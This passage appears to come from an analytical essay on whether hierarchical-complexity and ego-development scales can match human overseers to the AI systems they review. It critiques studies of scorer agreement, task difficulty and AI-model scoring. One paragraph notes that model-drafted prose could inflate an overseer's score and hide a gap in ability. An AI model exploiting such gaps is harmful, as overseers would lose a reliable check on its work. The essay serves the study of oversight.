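A dispute over another scale, STAGES, was about how closely scorers need to agree. STAGES measures ego development, or how people make sense of themselves and their experience. It is separate from the MHC, but its scorers do a similar job. People complete 36 sentences that begin with phrases such as "Rules are" or "When I am criticized", and a scorer infers a stage from what they write. Jane Loevinger created the test, and Susanne Cook-Greuter later revised its scoring as the Maturity Assessment Profile (MAP).

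Terri O'Fallon, who had trained as a MAP scorer, replaced the manual's examples with three questions about each completion: how abstract its subject is, whether it concerns individuals or collectives, and whether its stance is active or passive. To test the new system, O'Fallon and three other scorers used it on tests that already had MAP scores. Across 146 pairs of scores, the weighted kappa was 0.84, which the study, published in *Heliyon* in 2020, called "very strong" agreement.

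Merckoll rejects that conclusion in *An Examination of the STAGES Scoring System*. The accepted standard for scoring this test is 85% exact agreement. STAGES scores matched MAP scores much less often than that, and the four STAGES scorers also agreed with each other less than 85% of the time. Tom Murray, a co-author of the original study, accepts these facts in *A Response to "An Examination of the STAGES Scoring System"* (2023) but disputes the standard. He argues that 85% applies to two people who use the same method, whereas the study tested whether two different methods measure roughly the same thing, and that scores that nearly match are evidence that they do.

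Murray is right that a comparison of methods doesn't need exact matches. But 0.84 is weaker support than it sounds, since scorers who agree only half the time can reach 0.80. Murray also concedes that a stricter standard makes sense when individuals receive their own scores, because errors average out over a large group but not for one person. Assigning overseers requires the stricter standard, because a company deciding whether a particular engineer can review a particular change needs that engineer's score to be right.

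A plausible explanation for the four scorers' poor agreement is that three of them had received less than a day's introduction and there was no finished manual. Certification now takes about a year, and candidates have to get the overall stage right on ten tests in a row. In a later analysis, the five most recently certified scorers gave the correct score to 93% of single completions on average, and the lowest figure was 88%. Certification requires 85%, so these scorers had been selected for agreeing with the master scorer.

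Merckoll also found that O'Fallon's scores matched the MAP much better than the other three scorers' did. O'Fallon may have carried over habits from MAP training, or the others may have lacked practice. The data fit either explanation, and Murray allows for both.

The study had 71 tests at stages above "Strategist", the highest stage at which the two systems could be compared directly. For these tests, the researchers could only measure how well the STAGES scorers agreed with one another. Murray describes the agreement as "moderate to substantial", the conventional labels for kappas between 0.41 and 0.80. An earlier summary from the STAGES side, *A Response to Critiques of the STAGES Developmental Model*, calls it "strong". Agreement is thus weakest at the top of the scale, where an overseer of very capable AI systems would most need a precise score. All scores at these stages for paying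 clients now go to a second scorer.

Most of these figures come from people with a commercial interest in them. Dawson's company sold LAS assessments, Cook-Greuter's firm trains MAP scorers, and O'Fallon's organisation certifies scorers and sells STAGES assessments. Murray works for Open Way Solutions, and *Sentence completion assessments for ego development, meaning-making, and wisdom maturity, including STAGES* describes the company's automated scoring tool as in development. According to Murray, the 85% standard dates from when the test left academic research and companies began charging for results. However, the STAGES researchers published the table that Merckoll used against them, and Murray knew of no comparable public data on how well MAP scorers agree.

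### AI models as scorers

Madl and Cook-Greuter's study provides some data for the MAP, but it tests a machine scorer. The researchers further trained Qwen2.5, an open-weight language model with 72 billion parameters, on the MAP manual and related papers. They then used an evolutionary search to write and refine 75 rating scales, such as one measuring how far a completion reflects internal motivation. The model rates all 36 completions from 1 to 10 on each scale, and a simple statistical classifier turns the averages into a stage.

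The 86.1% agreement was between the AI scorer and Cook-Greuter, who had scored all 851 tests. In a separate blind trial, the AI scorer and a human scorer trained by Cook-Greuter's firm gave the same stage to 40 of 47 people, or 85.1%. With so few people, the true rate could be from about 72% to 93%. Still, the observed rate matches the agreement expected between trained human scorers, and the AI scorer had not been fitted to this person's judgements.

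Simply asking a model to score the tests worked much less well. When Madl and Cook-Greuter gave OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 the scoring manual and a brief instruction, the models matched the expert on 40.1% and 44.9% of tests, and some of their scores were off by three or four stages. Those models date from 2024 and 2025, so current ones may do better. The specially trained Qwen model matched the expert on only 59.2% of tests when it assigned stages directly, so the rating scales account for much of the final result.

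Another group gave a language model the STAGES rules. *Leveraging on large language model to classify sentences* lists 58 test sentences with expert MAP scores and the model's STAGES scores. The two scores match for only two of the first fifteen sentences. The experts gave "For me, development is extremely hard but rewarding" a 3, and the model gave it a 1. Madl and Cook-Greuter report a weighted kappa of 0.78 for the single sentences, apparently referring to this study. Some of the mismatch must come from the difference between MAP and STAGES, but the example shows that kappa can be respectable even when many scores don't match exactly.

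The highest agreement comes from a study that scored tasks rather than answers. In *Automated Generation of Complexity-Validated Decision Scenarios Using Large Language Models* (Doleh, Somers and Chinnam, 2026), AI models wrote 4,238 business decision problems, each meant to be simple, moderate or complex. Five AI judges from different companies then scored some of the problems for complexity, and their ICC was 0.997. Their scale combines four theories of task complexity, none of which is the MHC.

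The 0.997 applies to the average of all five judges. Solving the formula for a single judge gives an ICC of about 0.985, which is still very high. But both figures are based on the 44 problems for which every judge returned a usable rating. In a larger set of 220, the judges agreed less on more complex problems, with a correlation of −0.44. The problems were also written to differ widely, which raises the ICC for the reason given above.

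### Agreeing about the wrong thing

Doleh and colleagues used a fixed formula instead of the judges to score the full set of problems. The formula always gives the same problem the same score, so its self-agreement is perfect. Its scores correlated strongly with the number of words in the problem (0.91). Complex problems were meant to be longer, but that explains little of the correlation, which was still 0.86 among problems of the same intended complexity.

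High agreement shows that scorers respond to the same thing in a text, but not what that thing is. Two people who count the words in an essay will agree almost perfectly without learning how complex its reasoning is. In terms of the MHC, a scorer who is actually responding to length is measuring horizontal complexity.

The formula's four parts make this worry more concrete. The part closest to the MHC's idea of coordination measures how many elements a person has to consider at once, and it accounts for about 2% of the variation in the total scores. Nearly half comes from a part that adds up ten features, including the problem's size, ambiguity and variety. The cognitive complexity level may also have leaked into the text being scored. Each problem's record included a field for that level, and the scoring software had access to some of the fields in that group when it assembled the text.

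Length is less of a problem for the MAP scorer, but it still matters. The component that measures language complexity had a correlation of 0.88 with the stage the expert assigned, which fell to 0.56 after Madl and Cook-Greuter controlled for the number of words. So people at later stages write more, but their sentences also differ in ways that length does not explain. A classifier that only counted words of each kind was right 35.8% of the time, slightly worse than giving everyone the most common stage.

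Using scorers with different methods is a better test than using more scorers with the same one. Dawson's eight experts gave different reasons for similar scores. Some pointed to particular ideas, others to the speaker's social perspective, and others to abstraction and logic. Dawson inferred that they were all detecting the same underlying structure, but they might also have been detecting something that accompanies it, such as education or a large vocabulary. For ego development, Madl and Cook-Greuter acknowledge that no standard exists apart from expert judgement, so high accuracy means only that a scorer agrees with the experts.

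### Can fluent writing earn a level its writer hasn't reached?

A third engineer, reviewing the proposal to keep a separate stock count in each region, might write, "Every distributed system has to trade consistency against availability, and the right balance depends on what its users value." A scorer could reasonably call this metasystematic (12), because it weighs two kinds of system against each other. But software textbooks often make the same point. The engineer may have worked it out by comparing the two designs or remembered it from a lecture.

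Under the HCSS manual, a person gets credit only for coordinating the lower actions themselves, but a finished sentence doesn't show how its writer produced it. Someone who has memorised a principle may get credit for just stating it in a written comment, whereas a test with right and wrong answers would require them to apply it.

People seem to find it hard to inflate their scores on purpose. Murray cites five experiments by Redmore (1976) on Loevinger's sentence test. People who tried to appear less developed succeeded, but those who tried to appear more developed raised their scores by half a step at most. Only intensive study of the theory produced larger gains. Murray adds that spiritual or esoteric language isn't enough to reach the late STAGES levels.

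This is less reassuring for AI systems, whose training text could easily include the theory. A model can produce the third engineer's sentence on request, whether or not it could find the fault in a particular design. An overseer who drafts comments with a model's help can do the same. The score would then describe the model's prose and make the overseer appear closer to the AI's level than they are, which is more dangerous than making the gap look too large.

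Even when a person writes without help, their stage score may reveal little about their ability to solve problems. Cohn and Westenberg, in *Intelligence and Maturity*, combined 42 studies with 5,648 participants and found average correlations of only 0.20 to 0.34 between ego development and intelligence test scores. Squared, these correlations mean that the two measures share between 4% and 12% of their variation. This is not a flaw in Loevinger's test, which is meant to measure maturity rather than intelligence. The LAS may well track problem solving more closely, since it scores reasoning directly. But even a highly reliable stage score can be a poor predictor of whether a person will find a bug.

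Merckoll doubts that language alone can measure the latest stages, and Murray agrees that written tests probably become less adequate for them. A follow-up question would help, such as what each design does when the connection between two regions fails and a customer in each buys the last copy. The third engineer could explain this, but someone who had only memorised the sentence would probably get stuck.

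## Whether a higher order means a harder task

Even if scorers agree perfectly about a task's order, that order may not match how hard people find the task. In the fullest study of this question, Commons and colleagues used the five versions of the laundry problem to compare order with difficulty in practice.

### The laundry results

The 113 participants were unpaid volunteers from internet mailing lists, aged 18 to 70, and 78 of them had at least a bachelor's degree. The 102 items were predictions about a wash, and a Rasch analysis of the answers gave each item a difficulty in logits. The easiest primary item was at −4.56 logits and the hardest systematic one at 3.94. Every item was harder than all the items of the order below.

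The correlation between order and difficulty was .983, so an item's order was nearly enough to predict how hard people found it. (The paper gives r² as .975, but .983 squared is .966. The error figures in its appendix fit a correlation of .988, so the last digit is probably a misprint.)

On the paper's item map, the primary items centre on about −3.6 logits and the systematic ones on about 2.6. The four steps between them therefore average about 1.5 logits, which gives a first estimate of how much harder items become with each order. Under the Rasch model, someone who gets half of the formal items right would get 1/(1 + e^1.5), or 18%, right one order up and 5% right two orders up. These numbers come from a single family of puzzles and depend on the accuracy of the item difficulties.

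### Are there gaps between the orders?

According to the MHC, a task either requires a coordination or it doesn't, so nothing lies between order 10 and order 11. Difficulty should then jump from one order to the next instead of rising smoothly. Commons and colleagues tested this by sorting the items by difficulty and measuring the distance between neighboring items. The four distances that crossed from one order to another averaged 0.655 logits. Distances within an order averaged 0.03 to 0.08 logits, depending on the order, and the difference was far too large to be chance.

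But the test partly measures how many similar items the researchers wrote. Each order had between 12 and 30 items, many of them about the same table of washes, and adding more near-copies would shrink the distances within an order further. A fitness test with twenty races of about 100 metres and twenty of about 5 kilometres would also show a gap, because it has no races in between. In a better test, someone who doubts that the gap exists would try to fill it, for instance by writing a systematic problem with very clear data or a formal problem with confusing data.

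Commons and colleagues also predict that, as samples grow, items of the same order will converge on the same difficulty. In their data, the systematic items differ in difficulty by up to about 2 logits, more than the average step between orders. They attribute this spread to noise.

### Are the orders equally far apart?

The complexity gap is the difference between two orders, so it works best if each step up the scale adds the same amount of difficulty. Commons and colleagues argue that it does, and that this "allows one to treat orders as actual numbers". They compared each step in average difficulty with the step before it. The differences were about 0.07, 0.02 and 0.30 logits, and none was statistically significant. In a second test, a straight line fitted the difficulties about as well as a separate average for each order (p = .128).

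The paper acknowledges that failing to find a difference between the steps doesn't show that they are equal. The largest difference is at the top of the scale, where the step from formal to systematic seems to be about 0.3 logits smaller than the step from abstract to formal. The paper's formulas for the margin of error add some terms they should subtract, which nearly doubles the margin for this comparison. With the correct signs, the top step could be anywhere from 0.7 logits smaller than the one below it to 0.1 logits larger. The data are compatible with equal steps, but also with a top step only 60% as large as the one below it.

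In another check, the researchers moved each order up or down at random by a fixed amount, so that 7 might become 6.95 and 8 become 8.05, and measured how well the altered scale predicted difficulty. According to the paper's abstract, the orders would have to deviate by more than a quarter of an order before the fit became significantly worse. At a quarter of an order, however, the change was significant only by a lenient standard (p = .093), and it passed the usual 5% threshold at 0.35 of an order. Random shifts will usually worsen a good fit, and they are a poor way to find an uneven spacing that might fit better.

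The theoretical case for equal spacing is that people always move up an order by the same process. They find that the old approach fails, alternate between it and another, combine the two clumsily, and finally combine them well. But the same process can get harder each time, just as folding a sheet of paper in half is much harder the seventh time than the first.

No laundry item was above the systematic order, so even if the steps from 7 to 11 are equal, the study gives no estimate for the step from systematic to metasystematic. An overseer would face that step when comparing two database designs.

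### What happens when people give up

Everyone received the versions in the same sequence, from easy to hard, and the researchers counted missing answers as wrong. These two choices could produce most of the pattern even if complexity had no effect.

Suppose all five versions were equally easy and 100 people started the test. Everyone answers correctly until they get bored and leave, and ten people leave before each version after the first. Then 100 people get each primary item right, 90 get each concrete item right, and so on down to 60 for the systematic items. Difficulty appears to rise in exactly the predicted sequence. Items within a version appear equally difficult, because the same people are missing from all of them, and there is a clear gap between one version and the next.

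The paper doesn't report how many answers were missing, but its map of people and items suggests there were a lot. Each item asked whether a wash would get the stain out, so guessing should succeed about half the time. A person with a half-right rule should do even better. For example, if a cloth comes out clean only with powdered bleach and hot water, someone who considers only the bleach gets three of the four combinations right. Yet the average person on the map is at about 0.5 logits, which gives an 11% chance of getting a typical systematic item right. Mistakes alone would rarely produce a score that far below guessing, but counting unanswered questions as wrong easily could.

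The fixed sequence could also have had the opposite effect, making the later versions look easier than they are. Commons and colleagues note that working through the easy problems first helps people with the hard ones. The published results don't show which effect was larger. Giving the versions in random order and leaving unanswered items out of the analysis would have dealt with both.

I think the systematic version is still likely to be harder than the primary one, where the answer can be read off. But the study's numbers, including the 1.5 logits per order, are more precise than its evidence can support.

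### Order or amount of work?

If higher-order tasks also involve more steps, the extra steps might be what makes them hard. The laundry paper summarises an analysis that Commons presented in 2008 of four families of problems: laundry, algebra, infinity, and a balance beam with weights. For each family, a regression compared order with other features of the problem, such as the size of the numbers and the number of calculations required.

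Order was by far the best predictor in all four. The table gives standardised coefficients, which put the predictors on a common scale. A coefficient near 1 means the predictor tracks performance very closely.

| Problems | Order alone | Number of calculations, with order included | Extra variation explained by calculations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance beam | .977 | .218 | 2.5% |
| Algebra | .961 | .117 | 1.3% |
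| Laundry | .964 | .168 | 1.0% |
| Infinity | .921 | Negligible | Negligible |

The last column makes the number of calculations look almost irrelevant, but it depends on which predictor went in first. When two predictors overlap, the first one gets the credit for everything that either could explain. With two predictors, the extra variation that the second explains equals

β²(1 − r²)

where β is the second predictor's coefficient and r is the correlation between the two predictors. For the balance beam, 0.025 = 0.218² × (1 − r²), so r is about .7. For the laundry problems it is about .8. If the correlation is positive, as one would expect, the number of calculations would have explained 60 to 70% of the variation in each of these families on its own.

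The algebra problems provide a fairer comparison, because order and the number of calculations correlated at only about .2. With both predictors included, order had a coefficient of .943 and the number of calculations had one of .117. This is the best evidence that layers of organisation make a task hard in a way that extra steps don't.

Length may affect difficulty more in an overseer's work than in small puzzles. Such puzzles can vary only so much in length, while one code change may be thousands of times longer than another. Even if length hardly matters between five calculations and ten, it could matter a great deal between one page and a thousand.

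### Chemistry lessons

All these puzzles were designed to fit the model. School subjects are a harder test of it, because students bring prior knowledge and misconceptions to them. *Kompetenzmodellierung zwischen Forschung und Unterrichtspraxis* (Bernholt, Parchmann and Commons, 2009) adapts five of the model's orders, primary to systematic, into five levels of chemistry task. The lowest level requires everyday knowledge, the second isolated facts, the third a description of a process, the fourth a single cause and its effect, and the fifth several interacting causes.

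The main test covered combustion. Students from 19 classes in grades 6 to 11 took one of four versions, depending on their grade, and the versions shared many questions. Two smaller tests covered acids and bases, and redox reactions.

| Test | Students | Grades | Variation in difficulty explained by level | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combustion | 460 | 6–11 | 68–70% | .53–.64 |
| Acids and bases | 126 | 10 | 57% | .75 |
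| Redox reactions | 113 | 11–12 | 54% | .65 |

These are good results for a scale with only five levels and one idea behind it, but they are well below the laundry study's 97.5%. Oddly, the laundry paper cites this chemistry study and a 2008 balance-beam study for the claim that order explains over 90% of the variation in difficulty. Commons is an author of all three papers.

In the two right-hand columns, the percentage reflects any difference in average difficulty between levels, even if a higher level is easier than a lower one. The rank correlation measures how closely difficulty follows the predicted order. Squaring the combustion test's rank correlations gives only 28 to 41%, so some of its levels may have been out of order, or a few extreme items may have inflated the percentage in the table.

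Bernholt and colleagues looked at the items whose difficulty didn't match their level. Questions involving energy were harder than expected. Students were also misled by words such as "oxygen" or "hydrogen", and tended to say that something would burn even when there was no suitable fuel or too little heat to start a reaction. Such misleading words can make a task harder without raising its order. A code reviewer could similarly see the word "encrypted" and assume that the data is safe.

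The authors warn that complexity and difficulty are not the same. Their first level covers what students usually pick up outside school, and their second covers isolated facts from lessons, so these two levels differ in something other than coordination. Recalling a fact from a lesson doesn't require organising any everyday knowledge, so a difference in difficulty between the levels may only show which facts students had met more often.

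Bernholt and colleagues describe a similar scheme that another German group developed for physics. Its levels rise from one fact to two facts, one relation, two relations and finally an overarching concept. They also predicted difficulty, but the scheme's developer, Alexander Kauertz, called their accuracy unsatisfactory. This evidence is useful because it comes from outside Commons's circle, although it tests a different scale. *Assessing the complexity of students' knowledge in chemistry* continues the chemistry work with tests in grades 6 to 12. Because it used the students' results to classify the tasks, it is a less independent check on whether the classification predicts results.

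### Do other stage systems agree?

A researcher can score the same people with two systems and compare the results instead of measuring difficulty. If a scale built for moral reasoning ranks people the same way as the MHC, the two probably measure something in common.

*Domain-general and domain-specific developmental assessments* (Dawson, Xie and Wilson, 2003) compared the MHC's scoring system with Kohlberg's on 378 interviews about moral dilemmas, with people aged 5 to 86. The two sets of scores correlated at .92. Dawson's 2001 article in *The Genetic Epistemologist* gives an early account of these results. In another of Dawson's comparisons, which used three systems on three different interviews, the correlations ranged from .90 to .97.

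All these correlations are "disattenuated", meaning that the researchers corrected them for random error in the scores:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of A × reliability of B)

If both systems had a reliability of .85, a corrected .92 would correspond to an observed correlation of .78. The correction is reasonable when the question is whether two systems measure the same thing, but an employer would have to work with the uncorrected scores.

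The wide age range also makes agreement between scoring systems more likely, because even two systems that scored only vocabulary would both rate adults as more advanced than small children. A sample of adults with similar education would be more informative about overseers.

In a third comparison, Dawson and Kay examined 637 interviews. The two systems agreed within half an order 84 to 89% of the time from the formal to the metasystematic order, but only 50 to 61% of the time at the concrete and abstract orders. Dawson and Kay attribute the lower agreement to Kohlberg's system, because his youngest interviewees were 10 years old, too advanced to show the lowest stages. When they scored the examples in Kohlberg's manual with the MHC, 23% of those for stage 1 came out as concrete instead of primary, and 24% of those for stage 2 as abstract instead of concrete. In this comparison, the scale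 does best in the range that matters for overseers, though half an order is still a wide margin.

The comparison by Dawson and colleagues also found that development went in spurts and plateaus, and this pattern was clearer with the MHC's scoring than with Kohlberg's. It suggests that people reason mostly at one order for a long time, then move fairly quickly to the next, as a stage theory predicts. The scoring may exaggerate this pattern. A scorer who has to assign each passage a whole-number order can't record that someone is halfway between two orders, so gradual change could look like a jump.

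### Is the systematic order a separate stage?

In *Systematic and Metasystematic Reasoning*, Commons, Richards and Kuhn (1982) first argued that systematic and metasystematic reasoning go beyond Piaget's formal operations, building on them but differing in kind. They tested 110 students with a new instrument designed to detect both kinds of reasoning.

Kallio (1995) doubted that the systematic order is a stage beyond the formal one, and examined the question in *Systematic Reasoning* by giving people four tasks. A chemicals task and a version of the plant problem measured formal reasoning, while a balance-beam task and a task about comparing several systems were supposed to measure what comes after it. If systematic reasoning is only a mature form of formal reasoning, someone who scores 11 is just better at formal reasoning, and the scale has one stage too many.

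Dawson's 2001 article gives this doubt some support by matching the abstract, formal and systematic orders to Piaget's single formal operational stage. Commons, Ross and Miller published a set theory argument in reply, but it is about definitions and can't show how people's reasoning develops.

The laundry results don't settle the matter either. Systematic items were harder than formal ones, but formal items were also harder than abstract ones, and Dawson matches all three to a single Piagetian stage. The step from formal to systematic seems to have been the smallest of the four, as Kallio's view would suggest, but the margin of error is too wide to conclude much from this.

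The disagreement extends to other theories of adult development. Commons and Richards note that several theories describe similar kinds of postformal reasoning, and take this as evidence that such reasoning exists. Kallio (2011), in *Integrative thinking is the key*, also finds this overlap but questions the widespread claim that postformal thinking is a new stage. Since the theorists knew one another's work, their similar descriptions are weaker evidence than similar results from independent measurements would be.

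The dispute matters less for oversight than for developmental psychology. An engineer who can judge one cause at a time but not two interacting ones will miss the fault in the payment code, whether the missing ability is a new stage or the last part of an old one. A scale can measure this gap only if systematic checking is reliably harder than formal checking and there is a way to tell who can do systematic checking.

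### Intelligence and schooling

A scale can rank tasks correctly and still add nothing to what an employer already knows about people. Almost any sensible reasoning test has hard items that fewer people get right. The people who solve the systematic laundry problem might have high general intelligence (often called *g*), the common factor behind performance on many mental tests. They might also have the most education, or the patience to finish an unpaid online test.

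To rule this out, researchers would have to test whether adding a reviewer's stage to their intelligence and schooling better predicts some outcome, such as how many faults they find. None of the studies above did this.

Some later work has come closer to the right measurements. In Brazil, Golino's *Validando Estágios de Desenvolvimento do Raciocínio Indutivo* (2012) tried to validate stages of inductive reasoning, which is reasoning from examples to a rule. Golino, Gomes and colleagues (2014) followed with two exploratory studies in *The construction and validation of a developmental test for stage identification*. Commons was a co-author, so this line of research is at best partly independent. *Developmental Differentiation and Binding of Mental Processes with g through the Life-Span* describes a study that gave 468 people aged 11 to 85 an inductive reasoning test with developmental levels,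 along with tests of processing speed and working memory. The study was meant to trace how these abilities change with age. It could show how closely the levels correlate with other mental abilities, but not whether they predict anything more about someone's work than those abilities do.

In the chemistry study, students' scores on the combustion test correlated only .27 with their chemistry marks and .18 with their grade in school. These correlations correspond to 7% and 3% of the variance in scores, so the scores clearly weren't just a record of how long the students had been at school. But a measure of development should rise substantially between grade 6 and grade 11, and this one barely did. The levels predicted question difficulty much better than the scores reflected how far along the students were.

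The same students also took a set of logic puzzles about laundry, but Bernholt and colleagues leave those results out of their article. Comparing the two tests would have shown whether a student's stage on the puzzles is related to their reasoning in chemistry. An employer who used a general test to choose code reviewers would be relying on a similar connection between the test and skill at reviewing code.

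## Whether one scale fits both people and AI models

The evidence that higher-order tasks are harder comes from people. This is less of a problem for the complexity gap than it seems, because the gap compares a checking task with a human overseer. But an analyst would have to score a new checking task for every piece of work. A company would rather score the AI model once and, if it works at the systematic order (11), assign it only overseers at that stage or above.

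This shortcut assumes that the orders mean the same thing for a model as for a person. If they do, a model that can complete systematic tasks should also be able to complete formal ones, and should start to fail roughly where a person at the same stage would.

### Same score, different mistakes

A test has measurement invariance if test-takers of equal ability have the same chance of getting each item right, regardless of group. An item that breaks this rule shows differential item functioning. The invented percentages below are the chances of success for a typical person and typical models from two families, A and B.

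| Item | Person | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding up forty prices (primary) | 88% | 95% | 27% |
| Solving for one unknown (formal) | 50% | 73% | 73% |
| Solving two equations together (systematic) | 12% | 27% | 95% |
| Average | 50% | 65% | 65% |

In logits, the person's results are 2, 0 and −2, and model A's are 3, 1 and −1. Model A is one logit better on every item, so they differ only in ability, and one scale fits both. Model B has the same average as model A, but its results are −1, 1 and 3. The prices are four logits harder for model B than for model A, and the pair of equations is four logits easier.

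An analyst who saw only the averages would place model B next to model A and expect it to add up the prices correctly 95% of the time, but it does so only 27% of the time. Model B can't be assigned a stage, because it is more likely to succeed on higher-order tasks than on lower-order ones. To detect this pattern, researchers have to give people and models the same items, match those with equal total scores, and compare their results item by item.

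### Machines at order 0

Commons and colleagues accept that computers can perform actions, as organisms and social groups can. They put a computer running a written program at order 0, the bottom of the scale, because it does exactly what the programmer wrote. Order 1 starts with flexible responses, such as simple reflexes.

This seems to conflict with the definition of stage. A calculator with bracket keys completes 3 × (4 + 1), which is a concrete task, so it should be at stage 8. One way to resolve this is to credit the programmer, who decided that brackets come first. Under the MHC's scoring manual, people likewise earn a stage only by coordinating the lower actions themselves.

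Language models are harder to place on the scale. The software that runs them does a vast amount of simple arithmetic, which suggests order 0. But no programmer specified how the model should solve a pair of equations. Training adjusted billions of numbers until the model's answers improved, so the coordination didn't come from the programmers. Some of it may have come from the people whose worked solutions were in the training text.

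### A network for every order

Commons expected machines to move up the scale in a different way. The patent *Intelligent control with hierarchical stacked neural networks* (Commons and White, 2006) proposed a stack of neural networks, which are programs that learn by adjusting the strength of connections between simple units. Each network handles one order of complexity. The builder trains the networks from the bottom up, without skipping any order, and each network's output becomes the next one's input. Higher networks also send corrections back to lower ones.

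One of the patent's examples is a shoplifting detector with five networks, for orders 2 to 6. Together they detect movement, track the moving object, label it as a person or goods, link goods to people, and determine whether someone carrying goods has passed a checkout.

Commons and White argued that ordinary networks could not do the higher-level thinking that people do with ease. In earlier stacked networks, each level passed on less information than it received, so the work became simpler towards the top. A stack built on the MHC could in principle go beyond order 14, the highest they thought any human reached. Leite and Commons predicted in *Hyper Smart Developmentally Based Stacked Neural Networks* that androids designed on these principles would be at least as smart as humans.

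Developers train a language model as one large network on text of every order mixed together, and it can still do systematic tasks such as solving pairs of equations. A machine therefore doesn't need a separately trained network for each order. The model may still form something like a layer for each order during training, but its answers alone wouldn't show whether it has.

Leite, Mota and colleagues (2023), in *Hierarchical growth in neural networks structure*, tried a small version of the idea on the balance beam, where a child predicts which way a beam with weights on it will tip. They sorted the problems into four orders:

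- Concrete: only the weights or only the distances differ between the two sides.
- Abstract: both differ, and adding weight and distance on each side gives the right answer.
- Formal: both differ, and only multiplying weight by distance gives the right answer.
- Systematic: each side has two sets of weights, so the products have to be added up.

For each order, the researchers looked for the smallest network that could solve the problems. They built the more complex networks out of the simpler ones without overwriting them, and at the two highest orders their networks outperformed earlier simulations.

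The researchers sorted the problems into four sets before training a separate network on each, so the study doesn't show that a machine finds these problems hard in the same order as a child does. A single rule also solves all four sets: multiply each weight by its distance, add the products on each side, and compare the totals.

Suppose a balance beam has a weight of 3 at distance 4 on the left and a weight of 2 at distance 3 on the right. Adding weight and distance gives 7 and 5, and multiplying them gives 12 and 6, so both methods correctly predict that the beam tips left. With a weight of 5 at distance 1 on the left and a weight of 3 at distance 2 on the right, adding gives 6 and 5, which wrongly predicts left, while multiplying gives 5 and 6, which correctly predicts right. A child who can only add will solve the first problem and fail the second, but a machine that has learned to multiply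 may find them equally easy. The orders reflect the simplest rule that works for each problem, and a machine may never have used the simpler rules.

### Eighteen scales instead of one

In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) made the most thorough attempt to rate tasks in advance and then predict which ones AI models will get right. They rated 16,108 questions from 20 AI benchmarks, covering 63 tasks, on 18 scales from 0 to 5 or more. Eleven scales are for cognitive abilities, such as logical reasoning or understanding what other people believe, and five are for fields of knowledge. The other two measure how unusual the question is and its volume, which depends on how long a competent person would need to answer it.

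The volume scale separates length from the other demands, much as the MHC separates horizontal from hierarchical complexity. Zhou and colleagues give the example of an exercise with ten simple additions that is marked correct only if every answer is right. Someone who gets each sum right 95% of the time will get all ten right only about 60% of the time, though the exercise needs no more quantitative reasoning than a single sum.

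People took 30 to 60 minutes to rate 50 questions on one scale. At that rate, the full set would have taken at least 2,900 hours, so the researchers used GPT-4o instead. They gave it the description of one scale at a time, with three example questions for each level, and told it to reason step by step before choosing a whole number.

To check GPT-4o's ratings, five authors rated a sample of 50 questions per scale. Three of them rated each question and settled differences by discussion or majority vote. GPT-4o's agreement with the resulting ratings averaged 0.86 on an index where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what random ratings would produce. This is less close than it sounds, because two ratings one level apart on a six-level scale score 0.83. The average could therefore be 0.86 even if most of GPT-4o's ratings were a level off. The human raters' agreement with each other averaged 0.83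 before discussion.

The researchers then tested 15 models. They define a model's ability on a scale as the level at which it gets half the questions right, using only questions where no other demand is higher. For example, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B scored 4.3 for knowledge of natural science. Zhou and colleagues use each model's results separately, so adding new models doesn't change the other models' scores. In a Rasch analysis it could, because the difficulty of the questions would be estimated from the results of all the models.

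They illustrate the use of several scales with a model whose abilities on four of them are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a task that demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model should fail, because the task's demand on the second scale is two levels above the model's ability. Averaging would hide this problem, since the model's average ability is 2.25 and the task's average demand is 1.25. The MHC's single order could hide it in the same way.

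### Predicting success on new tasks

Zhou and colleagues trained a statistical predictor for each model. It takes a question's ratings and a measure of how hard the answer is to guess, and estimates the chance that the model will answer correctly. They compared it with two predictors that use the question's wording. One was a language model trained further for this purpose, and the other used word embeddings, which represent the meanings of words as lists of numbers.

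The table gives each predictor's AUROC, which is the probability that it rates a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. The figures are averages over the 15 models, weighted toward the more accurate ones.

| Questions to predict | Demand ratings | Trained language model | Word embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| From familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
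| From new tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| From new benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.48 |

The demand ratings did best on unfamiliar material, so descriptions of difficulty that make sense to people also help predict where AI models fail. However, the ratings were less useful for the reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering and are the closest in the study to today's models. On new benchmarks, the AUROC was 0.83 for GPT-4o but only 0.71 for OpenAI's o1. Zhou and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to gaps in their question set, including too few questions hard enough to make strong models fail.

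Good predictions don't establish measurement invariance, because each predictor is trained on one model's record. A predictor for the invented model B would predict its results well by learning that B is good at pairs of equations and bad at long sums. The models' success generally fell as the demands rose, which is more relevant. The fitted curves exaggerate how orderly this decline was, because the researchers added an artificial point of zero success at level 20 and gave it half the total weight. But most of the demands correlated negatively with success before any curve was fitted.

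This supports the general idea of rating tasks in advance more than it supports the MHC. None of the 18 scales counts coordinations. Zhou and colleagues also expect an important part of the predictive power to come from how unusual, long and guessable the questions are, none of which concerns hierarchical complexity.

### Are the levels the same for people?

Zhou and colleagues tested only AI models on their questions. To set the levels, they used a rule of thumb that each step up should make a question ten times rarer for people to solve. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, tried to base the levels on human results instead. They took success rates from school and reasoning tests, including the international PISA and TIMSS surveys. A language model then estimated what share of the world's population would answer each question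 correctly, allowing for differences in age, schooling, language and health. They define the level as

L = −log_B(p)

where p is that share and B is the factor by which success falls with each level. If B is 10, one person in 1,000 can answer a question at level 3. If B is 5, one in 125 can. Romero and colleagues estimate B separately for each scale, since level 3 in logic may be a rarer achievement than level 3 in general knowledge. After this adjustment, AI models were further ahead in knowledge than in other abilities, relative to people.

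Romero and colleagues argue that people and AI systems tend to make mistakes on the same questions, provided that researchers have a good measure of difficulty. They cite work on simple tasks such as addition and anagrams, where success falls as the items get harder. This is evidence that long sums are harder than short ones for both groups, but the same could be true of model B, which differs in that sums are harder for it than equations.

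Using a language model to estimate how well people would do is also risky. If the estimates reflect what is difficult for language models, people and models will look more alike than they are. The researchers tested their method by predicting the results of a whole sample from those of a subgroup. The best versions had small errors and mostly kept the questions in the right order, but this can't confirm the estimates for people who never took the tests.

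### Failing simple tasks and solving hard ones

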